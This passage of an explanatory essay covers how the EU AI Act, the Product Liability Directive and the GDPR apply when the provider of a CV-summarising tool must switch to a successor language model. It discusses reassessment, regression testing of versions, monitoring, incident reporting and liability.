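Suppose the software company starts selling the CV tool in 2028, after finding errors in 20 of 1,000 summaries and setting 3% as the limit for the upper confidence bound. A year later, the model developer announces that it will switch off the version behind the tool in six months. The company wants to move to the successor. To find out whether it needs a new conformity assessment, it has to work through the definition of substantial modification:

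1. **Does the system change after it has entered the market?** It does, because the model writes every summary.
2. **Did the company foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment?** If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
3. **If not, does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose?** The tool still summarises and ranks applications, so the answer depends on compliance.

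If the change is substantial, Article 43(4) requires a new assessment, even if the company sells no more copies and existing customers, such as the bank, keep using the tool.

The third question is hard to answer without a test. The Act's recitals refer to changes that "may affect" compliance and give a new operating system as an example, so a new language model can surely count too. The same or a lower error rate would not show that compliance is unaffected, because accuracy is only one requirement. The successor might make fewer errors overall but more on Greek CVs, or be easier to manipulate with hidden text, and the instructions for use would then be wrong.

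The dispute matters less under internal control, because the company has to retest the tool either way. It can't keep declaring an accuracy level that it measured on another model. A formal reassessment adds a review of the documentation and the quality management system, and a new declaration. For a product with a notified body, it can also mean an application, a fee and a wait.

Kirschner and colleagues therefore expect certified products to adopt new models later than uncertified ones. They cite public information that Prof. Valmed used an architecture based on GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Tandem Health, however, says it wants to keep releasing improvements daily instead of moving to quarterly releases. Daily releases are plausible for changes to menus or code lists, but less so for changes to the model itself. The CV tool's provider can move faster than either company because it alone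 initially decides whether a change is substantial.

### Can a company plan for a model that doesn't exist yet?

Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. The CV tool doesn't learn in use, so the company would have to rely on the definition of "substantial modification", which excludes planned changes for every kind of system.

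The guidance for medical AI supports this route. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and the initial assessment covered it. Such a change shouldn't count as a change to the certified medical device either.

For the CV tool, a plan might name the components the company may replace, the test each replacement must pass, the error limits for each kind of CV, and what happens if a replacement fails. The case for accepting such a plan is that the assessor can examine the test procedure in advance, even though the future model is unknown. The objection is that nobody can assess the performance of a model that hasn't been built. Annex IV requires a description of the planned changes to the system "and its performance", but a promise to use only replacements that pass the test specifies only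 the minimum performance.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the legislation does not definitively establish when a change to a certified learning system requires reassessment. The rules are no clearer on replacing the model. A cautious company would handle minor updates under its plan and reassess the tool when moving to a new generation of model.

A change of model raises a harder question for tools sold before December 2027, which are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification. But a tool that never had an initial assessment has no plan that could cover a new model, so a forced change could end its exemption. Its provider would have an incentive to keep an old model running for as long as possible, even if a newer one made fewer mistakes.

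### How much do versions differ?

Kremer and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 Thinking on the same 60 cases that an earlier study had used to test ChatGPT-4o. The newer model put the exact diagnosis first in 16 cases (26.7%), compared with 24 (40.0%) for the older one. When any of the top five suggestions counted, the two were almost level, at 58.3% and 60.0%. The change of model would therefore have mattered much more to a doctor who looked only at the top suggestion than to one who read the whole list.

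Sixty cases are too few to be sure that the newer model was worse, and the published totals don't show how many individual cases changed. But some newer models have also done worse than older ones in other tests, as Gemini 3 Pro did on questions about a supplied document.

Results can vary even when the model version stays the same. When Kirschner and colleagues asked Prof. Valmed each of 130 questions four times, the grades for its answers differed on 17 of them (13.1%). If the software company ran each CV only once on the old model and once on the new one, it would mistake some random variation for an effect of the update.

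### Pinned versions, regression tests and notice

The company can prepare for version changes in several ways.

| Measure | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version: the developer keeps serving one fixed model | The tool's behaviour stays close to what the company tested | It ends when the developer retires the model |
| Regression test: the same CVs go through the old and new versions | The company sees which summaries got worse | It needs access to both versions and people to check the results |
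| Contractual notice | The company has time to test and reassess | A small customer may not get it, and an urgent security problem can cut it short |
| Open-weight model on the company's own servers | No developer can retire it | The company has to maintain it, and it may fall behind the state of the art |

Pinning matters most between model retirements. Without it, the developer could improve the model under the same name, and the company would be legally responsible for a tool that had changed without its knowledge. Even with a pinned model, the error rate can change because the applicants' CVs keep changing.

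A regression test should compare the versions CV by CV. Suppose both versions summarize the same 1,000 CVs, and the old model makes errors in 20 summaries and the new one in 36. Both make errors on 8 of the CVs, only the old one on 12, and only the new one on 28. McNemar's test, one of the methods AESIA lists for comparing models, uses only the 40 CVs on which one version made an error and the other didn't. If both versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur less than 2% of the time. The company should conclude that the new model is worse at this task, and its 3.6% error rate also exceeds the 3% limit.

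Equal error totals can hide new errors. If both versions produced 20 faulty summaries but only five were faulty in both, the update would have fixed 15 summaries and introduced errors in 15 others. The company should read the new errors before accepting the model, because inventing a dismissal is worse than getting a job title wrong.

The guide also tells developers to prepare the data identically for both models. In the recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues describe, software extracts facts from each CV, converts the text into numerical vectors and compares those with the job description. If the new model also produces the vectors, the company has to convert all stored CVs and job descriptions again, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

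The company can reuse its old test CVs to compare versions, but it needs fresh ones for the accuracy figure in its new instructions. Checking 1,000 summaries at ten minutes each takes one person about 170 hours. Six months' notice is therefore enough if the successor is available from the start, but thirty days would force the company to use an untested model or switch off the tool. It could avoid that choice by testing a second model in advance, preferably from another developer.

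### Noticing errors after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The law doesn't specify how many outputs the provider has to check, but the monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and the risks.

Suppose people check 100 randomly chosen summaries from the bank each month, and the company investigates if six or more contain an error. At the expected error rate of 2%, this rule produces a false alarm about once every five years. If a change in the model doubles the rate to 4%, each month's sample has only a 21% chance of triggering an investigation, so the company would take almost five months on average to notice. At 10,000 applications a year, the bank would have received about 80 extra faulty summaries by then.

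The company could react much sooner by pooling samples from all its customers. But the CVs belong to job applicants and the bank controls access to them, so the sales contract has to provide for sampling that complies with data protection law.

Once the company has reason to think the tool no longer conforms, it must take corrective action and inform the bank. If it cannot restore the old model, it might have to switch off the summaries until it has a replacement. The duty concerns the tool rather than past decisions made with it, and does not expressly require the bank to reconsider the applicants it rejected during those five months.

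### Is a false statement about an applicant a serious incident?

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, usually within 15 days of learning about them. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
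- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A false statement can probably count as a malfunction, because the European Commission's draft guidelines on safety components include incorrect outputs and drifting performance among failures and malfunctions (paragraph 39). But the harm from most false statements about applicants is a lost interview or a damaged reputation, and the same guidelines exclude reputational harm and purely financial loss from the endangerment of health, safety or property (paragraph 40). The guidelines interpret the definition of "safety component", not "serious incident", though an authority would probably interpret harm to health or property similarly for both.

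That leaves fundamental rights. If the tool regularly misreads foreign degrees and the bank rejects more people of a particular ethnic origin as a result, that may be unlawful discrimination, which the company would have to report. It is less clear whether the company would have to report a single wrong date. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and it protects a fundamental right, so one could argue that every false statement about an applicant is reportable. On that reading, the CV tool's 2% error rate would lead to 200 reports a year from one bank. An authority is unlikely to want that and could reply that "serious" excludes isolated mistakes.

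For the same reason, anyone is unlikely to report the error unless it is part of a pattern, which only someone who counts errors by type of CV or group of applicants will see. A provider that monitors carelessly will find fewer incidents to report.

### Who pays for the error?

The Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that come from software updates within its control, so the software company couldn't avoid liability by blaming the new model. The model developer may be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes it is defective.

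All this would help a patient injured because a doctor followed a wrong answer from a medical chatbot. It does little for a job applicant, because the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Its recitals state that purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves create liability. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

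The applicant has a better chance under the General Data Protection Regulation. She can ask the bank for a copy of her personal data, which should include the summary if the bank has kept it, and she can have false statements corrected. If the bank's breach of the regulation caused her damage, she can claim compensation, including for non-material harm such as distress.

To recover lost earnings, she would have to show that she would have got the job if not for the false statement. If the bank interviewed ten of eighty applicants and hired one, that is hard to prove even when the error is obvious. She may win a modest sum for distress, which the bank can then try to recover from the software company under their contract. But first she has to suspect that a summary exists and ask to see it.
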